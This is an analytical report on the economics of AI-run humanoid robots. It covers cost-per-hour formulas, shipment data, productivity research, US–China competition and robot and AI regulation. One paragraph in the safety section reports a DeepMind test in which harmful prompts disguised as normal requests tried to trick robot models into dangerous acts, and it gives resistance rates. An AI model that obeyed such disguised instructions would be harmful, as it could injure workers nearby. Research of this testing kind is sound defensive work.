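Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training markedly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped little when the model moved to the real line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). A few weeks of specialists' time for one sorting job is still an installation cost, though it should be lower at the next plant with the same job.

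The 96% is also a poor guide to the robot's general ability, because the robot was prepared for one narrow task. In DeepMind's July tests of the previous model, an Apollo robot succeeded 68% of the time when picking things up from a table, 46% from the floor and 76% from a shelf. With a different, more dexterous hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The November model raised success rates by 30% to 100% over its predecessors in laboratory tests, depending on the task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. Even doubling the 36% success rate would leave more than a quarter of attempts failing.

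### Language models as robot drivers

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Each model practiced a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written. A simulation leaves out worn joints and greasy parts, so a model that does well in one may still struggle in a factory.

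Robot control systems have improved very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index based on the odds that one system beats another. The leading system's score rose 2.4-fold in the twelve months to August 2026 and more than ninefold from August to November, and language models now hold the top two places. A ninefold rise in odds doesn't mean that robots are nine times as useful. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time is a more practical measure, and it rose from 25% to 43% on five long-running benchmarks. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real machines remain unsolved.

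How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Long pauses between commands are one obstacle. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, attributes them to the models' slow reasoning and limited internet speeds, and says engineers can probably overcome both.

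The best systems are also expensive to run. Playground projects that, if the recent pace of progress holds, the top system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. Twelve dollars buys 14 minutes of factory labor in Germany, 16 in the United States, 38 in Japan and more than an hour and a half in China. At that price, a robot would cost more than a person on any task the person can finish in a few minutes, even in Germany. For robots to compete on those tasks, computing costs would have to fall a long way, or a smaller model on the robot would have to do the routine work.

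### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost of a robot that does one person's job can be written as:

C = (P/L + M + E + s × W) / v

C is the robot's cost for the amount of work a person does in an hour. P is its price and L is its working life in hours, so P/L is its purchase cost per hour of use. M and E are its hourly upkeep and energy costs. W is a worker's hourly labor cost, and s is the share of a worker's time needed to supervise each robot, so s is 0.1 if one person looks after ten robots. The robot's speed relative to a person's is v, so v is 0.5 if the robot takes twice as long.

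The robot is worth buying when C is less than W. Rearranging the formula gives the labor cost at which the two are equal:

W* = (P/L + M + E) / (v − s)

If the share of a person's attention that a robot needs (s) is as large as its speed relative to a human (v), the robot won't save money at any wage. A robot that works at 40% of human speed and needs 40% of a person's attention loses money in both Germany and China, because the employer pays for as much labor as the robot saves.

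*Humanoid Robots 2026*, a report by the consulting firm Roland Berger, projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000, including training. A $30,000 robot that works two shifts a day for three years runs for 12,000 hours, so its purchase price comes to $2.50 an hour. Annual upkeep at a tenth of the price adds $0.75 an hour and electricity adds about $0.10, for a total of about $3.35. Roland Berger estimates about $2 an hour, which would fit a longer working life or a lower price. Neither figure includes the cost of running a large AI model over the internet.

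The table applies the formula to the labor costs in the earlier tables, using the upper limit of $7 for China. The first case assumes a robot that works as fast as a person and needs no supervision.

| Economy | Hourly labor cost | Robot at full speed, no supervision | Half speed, one supervisor per ten robots | 40% speed, one supervisor per four robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $52 | $3.35 | $17.10 | $40.90 |
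| United States | $44 | $3.35 | $15.50 | $35.90 |
| EU | $37 | $3.35 | $14.10 | $31.50 |
| South Korea | about $25 | $3.35 | $11.70 | $24.00 |
| Japan | $19 | $3.35 | $10.50 | $20.30 |
| China | under $7 | $3.35 | $8.10 | $12.80 |

A perfect robot would be cheaper than a worker in all of these economies. At half speed with light supervision, the break-even labor cost is about $8.40 an hour, so the robot costs less than a worker everywhere except China. At 40% of human speed with one supervisor for every four robots, the break-even rises to about $22. The robot then costs more than a Japanese worker and slightly less than a Korean one, but German and American firms still save around $10 an hour. If each supervisor could watch only two robots, the robot would cost more than a worker in every economy.

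AI-run robots are close to breaking even, so moderate differences in labor cost can determine whether they are worth buying. Wages mattered less for the conventional robot in the threshold model, which paid for itself at labor costs of both $19 and $52 an hour. Germany and the United States will probably adopt AI-run robots first, and China last.

The assumed price matters most where labor costs are low. At $20,000, the half-speed robot would break even at about $5.70 an hour, which might make it worth buying in some Chinese factories. If a capable machine costs $100,000, the break-even is about $27 an hour, and only factories in the United States and the richer parts of Europe would buy it. A factory running one shift would also pay nearly twice as much per hour, although renting could help by letting several customers share a machine. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations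 Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* names Unitree and AgiBot, another Chinese maker, as the main promoters of rental in China.

Humanoids also compete with other machines. The $250,000 conventional system, running two shifts, does a person's hour of work for about $4.70 before maintenance, less than a third of what the half-speed humanoid costs in the United States. According to IFR, industrial robots tend to have fewer joints, suited to one task, which makes them easier to control, faster and more reliable. Humanoids make sense where a conventional robot would stand idle or need constant reprogramming. An ordinary arm run by a trained model may suit many of those jobs better than a machine with legs, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on a two-armed robot with simple grippers. The statistics do not yet separate such arms from conventional robots, so humanoids are the only AI-run robots whose spread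 can be measured.

### Who makes humanoids, and what they do

Of all the humanoid robots shipped worldwide between January and June 2026, more than 97% came from Chinese companies, according to TechNode (2026). Fortune (2026) reports a Barclays estimate of about 85% for 2025, when the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer. The market research firm IDC (2026) puts the 2025 share at 95%, so the apparent rise may be partly due to differences in counting.

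The totals are uncertain too. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide, and a claim by a Chinese industry alliance that Chinese vendors alone shipped more than 30,000. The most detailed count is from Counterpoint Research (2026), and ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) reports its third-quarter figures. The table's third-quarter numbers for each maker are calculated from market shares.

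| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 (over 43%) | about 4,600 (28.8%) |
| Unitree | over 7,000 (31%) | about 4,200 (26.1%) |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 (4.4%) | about 3,200 (19.8%) |
| Galbot | over 1,100 (5%) | about 800 (5.0%) |
| Booster Robotics | not in the top five | about 850 (5.3%) |
| Leju Robotics | 650 (2.9%) | not in the top five |
| World | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

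The industry alliance suggests that almost all humanoid shipments are in China, where labor is cheapest, so the prediction that humanoids would go first to high-wage countries looks badly wrong. But few of these robots replace factory workers. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. AgiBot's small X2, for example, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as in unmanned pharmacies. The hourly cost formula has little bearing on a dancing robot, which earns money because it is a novelty. It also doesn't apply to robots that people steer all day to record demonstrations. Low Chinese wages are an advantage for that work because it takes so many hours of human labor.

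Roughly 2,900 of the humanoids shipped (13%) went to manufacturing and 1,100 (5%) to logistics. Factories worldwide installed an average of about 300,000 conventional robots per half-year in 2025, so the humanoids shipped to manufacturers equal around 1% of that number. AgiBot's customers include Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot has tested its machines on lines at the battery maker CATL. Some of these buyers may be learning how to use the robots without saving money yet, and China's industrial policy encourages such trials.

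The factory share probably rose in the third quarter. UBTECH, which sells mainly to carmakers and electronics firms, shipped about three times as many robots that quarter as in the previous six months. Its growth accounts for roughly half of the increase in the world's quarterly shipments. Counterpoint, however, identifies services, including shops, theme parks and public transport, as the new source of growth.

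Forecasters disagree about how soon factory work will dominate. In its report on 2025, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of installations in 2027, up from 18% for manufacturing and logistics in early 2026. In a more cautious August report, it expected industrial and service uses to overtake performances and research within five years. IDC forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, almost two-thirds as many as the 806,000 conventional robots that IFR expects factories to install in 2029. But IFR, whose members mostly sell conventional robots, doubts that humanoids will become general factory helpers in the near or medium term, and says their use in real production is limited to demonstrations and pilots.

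American firms have some of the strongest reasons to buy humanoids but fewer to choose from, because a ban on new foreign models since July 2026 keeps out the latest products of the largest makers. Even a $100,000 American robot working at half speed, with one supervisor for ten machines, would break even at a labor cost of $27, well below the American level. At 40% speed with one supervisor for every four robots, the break-even would rise to about $73, which is more than even German firms pay.

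### Reliability, safety and unions

Reliability affects the formula by changing how much supervision robots need. In the bracket example, raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% would cut mistakes from five an hour to about one per eight-hour shift, so one person could supervise many more robots. A mistake that stops a car line costs far more than a minute of someone's time, so carmakers have reason to keep AI-run robots on side jobs like kitting until failures become rare.

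Safety certification is harder for humanoid robots than for robot arms. A conventional arm usually works behind a fence and stands still when someone presses the emergency stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. An inspector can check a fixed program's path in advance, but has to judge a trained model largely by testing it, and tests can't cover every situation. If the inspector requires a fence, the robot loses much of the advantage of working in spaces built for people. If a rule required one person to watch each robot, the robot would save money only if it worked faster than a person.

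A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can be tricked into dangerous acts. DeepMind published a test of this that used hundreds of harmful prompts disguised as normal requests. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of the attacks, compared with 82% for an earlier robot-reasoning model. 凤凰网 notes that the 99.5% score is for Argon, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes.

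Workers can also refuse to accept the machines. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, said it would not allow any humanoid robots into the company's plants without an agreement with management. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and plans to start using it in 2028 at its factory in the US state of Georgia.

Korean car plants are already full of conventional robots, so their unions have not kept machines out. They probably resist humanoids more because welding and painting robots left most of the final assembly to people, and humanoids might not. A union can also reduce the savings from robots without blocking them. If Hyundai had to promise not to lay anyone off, each robot would save a wage only when a worker retired or quit and was not replaced. Korea's ageing workforce would make such departures more common, but the savings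 would arrive years after the company had paid for the machine. In Georgia, Hyundai would face higher average wages than in Korea and would not need the Korean union's consent, so both labor costs and resistance at home favor starting there.

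## What uneven adoption does to competition between countries

If humanoids work well at Hyundai's plant in Georgia, the company may build cars there more cheaply than its rivals, sell more of them and learn more about the next generation of machines. Governments expect something similar to happen to whole countries. In their view, robots lower the cost of products, which wins customers and raises output. Higher output brings experience and data that make the next robots cheaper, so the country buys more of them and its early lead grows by itself. Economists have studied the early steps in this chain much more closely than the later ones.

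### Productivity and unit costs

The saving on a whole product is much smaller than the saving on a single task. Suppose tasks that suit robots make up 5% of a factory's costs. The $250,000 system in the threshold model saves about 75% of the cost of such tasks at Japanese wages, so the cost of each product falls by 3.75%. It falls by 4.6% at German wages and about 1.6% at $7 an hour in China. Robots therefore reduce the advantage of cheap labor, because the same machine does a task for about the same cost in every country.

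Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, made the best-known estimate of how much robots add to productivity. They compared industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. Without robots, productivity would have been about 5% lower by the end of the period. Prices also fell where firms used more robots.

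Later estimates are mostly smaller. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) collects 1,813 estimates from 81 studies. One repeated Graetz and Michaels' analysis using only manufacturing and mining, where most robots are, and found half as large an effect on productivity and no clear effect on prices. Another extended the data and found a much weaker effect from 2008 to 2017 than before 2008. A study of South Korea, the country with the most robots per worker, found no direct effect on productivity.

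Schneider also tested for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results and leave out disappointing ones. The test first puts every estimate on a common scale, the partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error (its margin of uncertainty), and df is roughly the number of observations. The next step relates r to its own standard error, SE:

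r = β₀ + β₁ × SE

If researchers published everything, imprecise studies would err in both directions and β₁ would be close to zero. If they published mainly positive results, the imprecise studies in print would show the largest effects and β₁ would be well above zero. β₀ is the correlation a perfectly precise study would find.

Schneider found β₁ to be around 2, which counts as substantial to severe bias, and β₀ to be between 0.007 and 0.021, depending on the method. Squaring 0.021 shows that robots account for less than 0.1% of the variation in productivity that other factors leave unexplained. Schneider works for VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, which has no incentive to understate the benefits of robots.

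The tiny correlation is evidence against the idea that a national lead in robots has already produced a large national lead in productivity. Robots could still be useful to the firms that buy them. They are a very small part of investment outside the car industry, so even profitable robots would barely affect the productivity of a whole country or industry.

### Market share

Individual firms gain much more than countries do. Koch and co-authors found that Spanish manufacturers increased output by 20% to 25% within four years of adopting robots, while labor's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Using data from 1994 to 2014, Alguacil Marí, Lo Turco and Martínez-Zarzoso found in *What is so special about robots and trade?* that Spanish manufacturers became much more likely to export after they began using robots.

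Firms that buy robots tend to be more productive already and often grow faster anyway, as Acemoglu et al. (2025) point out. Both Spanish studies therefore compared adopters with similar firms that did not adopt. This adjusts only for differences that appear in the data, so a firm that bought robots because it had just won a large contract could still inflate the result.

Some of the adopters' growth also comes at the expense of other firms in the same country. If adopters make 30% of an industry's output and grow by 22%, the industry grows by 6.6%, provided no other firm shrinks. If they take all their new customers from domestic rivals, the industry does not grow. Koch found substantial job losses at Spanish firms without robots, so the national gain was smaller than the adopters' gain.

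Firms may also keep the savings instead of cutting prices. Suedekum and Woessner's *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (2019) covers six European countries from 2004 to 2013. Robots raised productivity most in firms that were already the most productive, and those firms increased their markups, the margin between price and cost. Sales also became concentrated in fewer firms. A company that takes its savings as profit has more to invest later but gives foreign customers no immediate reason to switch to it.

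*Robot adoption and export performance* found that robots helped large firms in China gain export market share but did not help small and medium-sized firms do so. This fits the German evidence that a few large plants own most of the robots. A country with many large exporters should therefore gain more from the same number of robots than one with many small firms.

Country-level evidence suggests that robots help exports, but it does not show that early adopters win lasting market share. In a thesis covering many countries, Nurillaev found that robots increased exports of intermediate goods (parts and materials for other manufacturers) from both rich and developing countries, and exports of finished goods from rich countries. *Robots and Export Quality*, a World Bank paper, found that robots improved export quality, mostly for developing countries and for goods that had been of lower quality.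 Late adopters may therefore have more to gain than countries that already make good products.

Production can also move back to high-wage countries, which is called reshoring. Schneider cites an earlier review of many studies that linked reshoring to automation. IFR expects new factories in high-wage economies to increase demand for robots. Those factories would shift some output away from countries that compete on cheap labor.

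### Experience, data and cheaper machines

Productivity gains from robots seem to grow with use only up to a point. In Schneider's comparison, the lightest users gained least, probably because firms must first retrain staff and reorganize production. One of the studies found the strongest gains at middling levels of robot use and none at the highest. If that holds generally, leading countries gain less and less from additional robots, while countries that are catching up get past the costly early stage.

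Data from conventional robots is of limited use for training AI. A welding arm that repeats one path a million times records little about how to pick up a loose bracket. AI-run robots produce more useful data, and most humanoids are Chinese, but few of them work in factories yet. Access to a factory can also matter more than owning one. Google DeepMind, for example, makes no cars but tested its model on Mercedes-Benz lines. Chinese regulators evidently think the data matters, since they blocked the sale of ABB's robot business partly over it, but how much of an advantage it gives is unknown.

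A rough calculation shows how strongly the whole chain could reinforce itself. Let g be the share of an initial lead in robots that returns as additional robots after one round of the chain. The lead eventually grows to:

final lead = initial lead / (1 − g)

In the Japanese example, robots cut costs by 3.75%, so 10% more of them would cut costs by roughly another 0.4%. If firms pass all of this on to customers and sell 4% more for each 1% cut in price, output and the robots needed to produce it would rise by about 1.5%. That makes g 0.15 and turns a 10% lead into a 12% lead.

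Cheaper machines could widen the lead much more. Suppose making 10% more robots lowers their price by 1%. In Cheng and colleagues' Chinese survey, a 1% fall in price led automating firms to use about 3.8% more equipment per production worker. Adding this effect raises g to 0.53 and the final lead to 21%. The responses of sales and robot prices are assumptions, but with these values most of the reinforcement comes from cheaper machines. If robot makers charge every country the same price, however, foreign factories buy more robots too and the lead stays near 12%.

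Japan produced 46% of the world's robots in 2022 and accounted for 36% of exports, according to ITIF. Although it was the largest producer, it fell behind South Korea in robots per worker.

Companies also build factories abroad. Brazil installed almost 4,300 robots in 2025, 38% more than in 2024, and IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was probably responsible. Installations by carmakers in Brazil rose by about 1,400, more than the national increase of about 1,200, so other industries installed fewer robots than the year before. China's lead in carmaking thus probably increased automation in a country far behind it. The profits may return to China, but Brazil gets the plants and the experience of running them.

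### Ding's theory of diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power more by spreading a new technology through their economies than by inventing it. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. A country that adopts one widely raises productivity across its economy and can overtake a richer rival. The older view, which Ding calls the leading-sector theory, holds that power goes to the country that dominates the newest industries.

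Ding tests the theories against three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain led the first because machinery spread across many trades. Evening lectures at mechanics' institutes gave ordinary workers engineering skills, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs.

The United States overtook Britain, even though Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let many American industries make goods in volume. He finds that American firms also applied basic chemical processes more widely than German firms did.

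Japan's rise in the 1980s is Ding's most useful test, because the two theories predict different outcomes. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book in the IMF's magazine, how strongly American policymakers feared that Japan's lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economy. Instead, computers spread faster through American offices and services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding attributes the difference largely to the wider supply of people with software engineering skills in the United States.

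*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews and a reply by Ding. The reviewers mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention. Drezner argues that Ding's theory explains the past but is of little help in picking the next general-purpose technology. He adds that if such technologies take decades to raise productivity, one country begins to overtake another long before any politician can respond. Wei and Solingen think Ding sometimes infers good institutions from a technology's spread, which makes his explanation circular. They also ask what happens when governments deliberately obstruct a technology or depend on foreign suppliers for it.

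Ding replies that researchers can spot general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many patent fields mention them. He concedes that his book does not explain why some countries build better training systems than others, and suggests that decentralized systems may adapt faster.

Kang's simpler explanation for why Japan fell short is that it had too few people. Japan would have needed far higher output per person than the United States to match its economy, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These figures can't be on the same basis, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85% per person implies a total of about 43%.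 The 71% probably reflects the strong yen at the time. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows, and the Japanese case is weaker evidence for the theory.

Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it has more software engineers throughout its economy and its firms use digital technology more. The 2026 figures only partly support this. AI software fits his definition of a general-purpose technology, and American workers use it more than European workers do, but the estimates for China are too poor to compare it with the United States. Industrial robots fit the definition less well. Three groups of industries buy most of China's new robots, so its factory lead looks more like dominance of a few sectors than spread through the economy.

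Seow, another reviewer, asks who decides what counts as successful diffusion. The choice of measure can greatly change how a country ranks. China fell from third to 22nd in robot density because of a new count of workers.

### Chinese factories, American models and computing

In late 2026, China leads in deploying machines in factories, and the United States leads in AI models and the computers that run them. The table compares the two countries. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The model scores come from an Artificial Analysis index, where higher is better.

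| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New industrial robots, 2025 (IFR) | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| Best model with downloadable weights, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | Amazon Ergo, 323 |
| Best publicly available proprietary model, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | no figure | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 |
| One of the largest AI data centers, in H100-equivalents (Cottier and Bye) | about 81,000 (Horinger) | about 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |

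The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the open model's score. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its developer released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

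Raschka's measure covers only models the public can use, so American laboratories may be further ahead with unreleased ones. It also reduces each model to one score, which may not show how well the model handles a particular job. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips.

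The gap in computing is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of a Huawei-owned data center in Inner Mongolia for *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could use. They used sales records to infer which chips were probably inside.

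Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in China has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, with a range of about 3% to 12%. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The paper projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

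One site can't represent a country, but Huawei's total output supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that it is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, measured in computing capacity. A chip shortage limits both the size of the models a company can train and the number of people who can use AI agents, so it could slow the spread of AI through Chinese offices even if Chinese models stay close to American ones.

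China and the United States each have strengths that partly make up for their weaknesses. Chinese factories can run robots on small AI models that need little computing, and American companies can import robots or test their models in foreign plants. For other countries, downloadable Chinese models matter more than the American lead. A firm in Japan or Italy with the necessary computers can run one that is only about three months behind the best public model, without depending on an American provider.

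### Japan, South Korea and Europe as suppliers

Japan, South Korea and Europe have no model developers that match the American leaders, but the United States and China both need what they make. According to ITIF, Japan, Germany and China are the main sources of servo motors, speed reducers and precision sensors, the parts that let a robot arm move accurately. The United States has no large company that mass-produces industrial robots, and it supplied only 5.4% of the world's robot exports in 2022, though the American company Teradyne owns Universal Robots, the leading maker of robots designed to work beside people.

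South Korea is stronger in chips than in robots. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. A shortage of this memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its expected domestic supply of the memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

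Uneven adoption threatens suppliers less than it threatens companies that compete directly with fast adopters, because suppliers can earn money whichever country adopts fastest. A Japanese maker of speed reducers gains when Chinese factories buy more robots, but it loses if Chinese suppliers learn to make the parts themselves, just as Chinese robot makers have taken over much of their home market. South Korean and German carmakers are more exposed because they compete with Chinese firms that are automating quickly.

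### Does a lead push rivals to cut safety work?

A firm that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In simplified form, it gains by skipping a test if:

s × V > p × H

V is the profit at stake, and s is the added chance that a rival takes it during the delay. H is what an accident would cost the firm, and p is how much the test lowers the chance of one. Suppose a robot maker is competing for a contract worth $20 million in profit, and a month of testing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing it. If the test lowers the chance of a $50 million accident by two percentage points, the delay costs the firm $2 million on average and the test saves it only $1 million, so the firm skips the test.

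If the accident would also cost workers and neighbors $200 million, the test is worth $5 million to everyone combined, and the firm should run it. The pressure to race is harmful because firms ignore costs that fall on others. Uneven adoption can increase this pressure, since customers who see a rival's machine working are less willing to wait. If every competitor has to run the same test, s falls toward zero and the firm has no reason to skip it.

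There is little evidence that national rivalry weakens robot safety. The studies of productivity and trade measure output, prices and exports, not accidents or the length of tests. Rivalry has clearly produced calls for faster adoption, and ITIF says that letting China win in robotics would be "highly problematic". But ITIF's proposals are mainly about money and strategy, not weaker safety rules. The American ban on new foreign humanoid robots even works against faster adoption.

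A government can also feel pressure from a rival's lead that doesn't exist. ITIF's report on American robot policy projected that China would pass South Korea in robot density by 2026 if its growth continued. The projection used the old count of Chinese workers, and China's density in 2025 was still less than a fifth of South Korea's. A government that relaxed its rules to close such a gap would be taking on risk because of a statistical error.

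Countries lose little by waiting to adopt conventional robots. Even on Graetz and Michaels' estimate, which later work suggests is too high, a country that gained nothing from robots for a year would lose about 0.36% of output per hour. It could recover much of that by buying better and cheaper machines later. Consumers in countries with few robots also benefit when robots abroad lower the price of imports, although those countries' factories may lose sales.

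AI developers have stronger reasons to hurry, because their leads are short. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days earlier. If Anthropic had spent another 64 days testing before release, the two models would have come out on the same day, and customers could have downloaded the Chinese one. The delay would have hurt Anthropic less if it had used the model internally in the meantime or had a better one nearly ready. A larger American lead over China would ease this pressure only slightly, since American developers also compete with one another.

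## Which countries gain influence over safety rules

When every robot maker has to run the same safety test, none of them loses customers by running it. Few governments can impose a test that widely. A government can influence safety rules by setting conditions for selling in its market, sending experts to write technical standards, withholding technology that other countries need, or regulating developers based in its territory. Heavy use of robots or AI helps a government do some of these things but hardly matters for others.

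A country can also have a strong say over factory safety rules but very little over safety rules for frontier AI models. Factory rules deal with dangers such as a robot arm striking a worker or a humanoid falling on one. Frontier-model rules deal with what the most capable AI models might do, or help people do, such as break into computer systems.

### The Brussels effect

EU law covers business done in the EU, but many companies follow EU rules in other countries too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which led companies to change their products in several other countries and influenced other governments' laws. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the EU's AI rules would spread in the same way. They call the change in products a de facto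 effect and the copying of laws a de jure effect.

The de facto effect depends on two decisions by each firm. A firm stays in the EU if its profit there is larger than the cost of complying. It then has to choose between selling the compliant product everywhere and making a separate version for Europe. In simplified form, it sells one version everywhere if:

D > v × R

D is the yearly cost of maintaining a separate version. R is the firm's sales outside the EU, and v is the share of those sales it would give up by following EU rules there, through higher costs or lost customers.

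Suppose a robot maker sells $1 billion a year, 10% of it in the EU, which matches the EU's share of new robots in 2025. If making a separate European model costs $10 million a year, the firm will sell the European version everywhere as long as doing so costs less than 1.1% of its sales outside the EU. If the rule came instead from China, which buys 59% of new robots, and the firm made that share of its sales there, its sales elsewhere would be only $410 million and the limit would be 2.4%. On market size alone, China is better placed than the EU to set rules for robots.

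Market size is only one of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions. The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects, officials must be able to write workable rules and enforce them, and customers must keep buying the product when its price rises. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to struggle to spread its rules abroad because companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market. But they thought Chinese rules might spread through exports, which is now realistic for humanoid robots because Chinese companies ship nearly all of them.

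They considered machinery and medical devices among the most likely cases for a Brussels effect, because redesigning a machine for one region is expensive. The effect tends to fail for chatbots, since a company can often switch off a feature for European users at little cost. Some American firms responded to the EU's law on online platforms by changing only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

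The EU's AI rules can spread to other countries despite the cost of compliance. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add 6% to 10% to investment in developing high-risk systems, and a study it commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Firms that stay in the EU have to pay this anyway, and much of it only once, so offering the same system in other countries costs little extra.

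Early evidence of the AI Act's influence abroad comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation sample of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most commonly in the United States, The Brussels Times reports. The Act covers foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results used there, so Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) goes too far in describing these companies as having no legal obligation to follow it. Citing the Act is also much easier than changing a product, and a company can cite it because of the hiring software it sells in Germany while leaving the version it sells in Texas unchanged.

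Rules can affect firms outside their legal scope through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of four African countries, points out that European customers may ask a supplier for evidence and include audit clauses in its contracts even when the Act doesn't apply to it directly.

### Rules in force and rules postponed

A strict law has less influence while its main requirements are on hold. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the required standards only in October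 2026.

| Economy | Robots and other machines | AI systems and models |
|---|---|---|
| EU | New Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027 | AI Act: general-purpose models since August 2025, listed high-risk uses from December 2027, AI in regulated products from August 2028 |
| South Korea | Workplace-safety law | AI Basic Act since January 2026, with small fines and a grace period of at least a year |
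| Japan | Workplace-safety law | AI promotion law since 2025, with no fines |
| China | National standards, some of them compulsory | Security reviews of public generative AI services since 2023, compulsory labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 |
| United States | Workplace-safety law, voluntary standards, ban on new foreign humanoids | No general federal law, but some state laws |

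The Machinery Regulation is the most important of these for AI-run robots. It requires an outside body to assess any machine-learning system that keeps changing its behavior and performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when someone comes near. A manufacturer could avoid the assessment by letting the trained model choose the robot's movements and leaving the emergency stop to a conventional controller. That would probably be good for workers too, since an inspector can check a conventional controller more thoroughly than a trained model.

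South Korea's law resembles the EU's in singling out "high-impact" uses, such as health care and lending. It also puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and requires large foreign AI companies to name a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Foreign companies therefore have far less reason to change a product for South Korea than for the EU.

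Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy parts of its law, and South Korea fits that prediction better than Japan. Japan's law relies on companies' cooperation. The government can investigate problems and issue guidance but cannot impose penalties. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the EU, and so far it has not.

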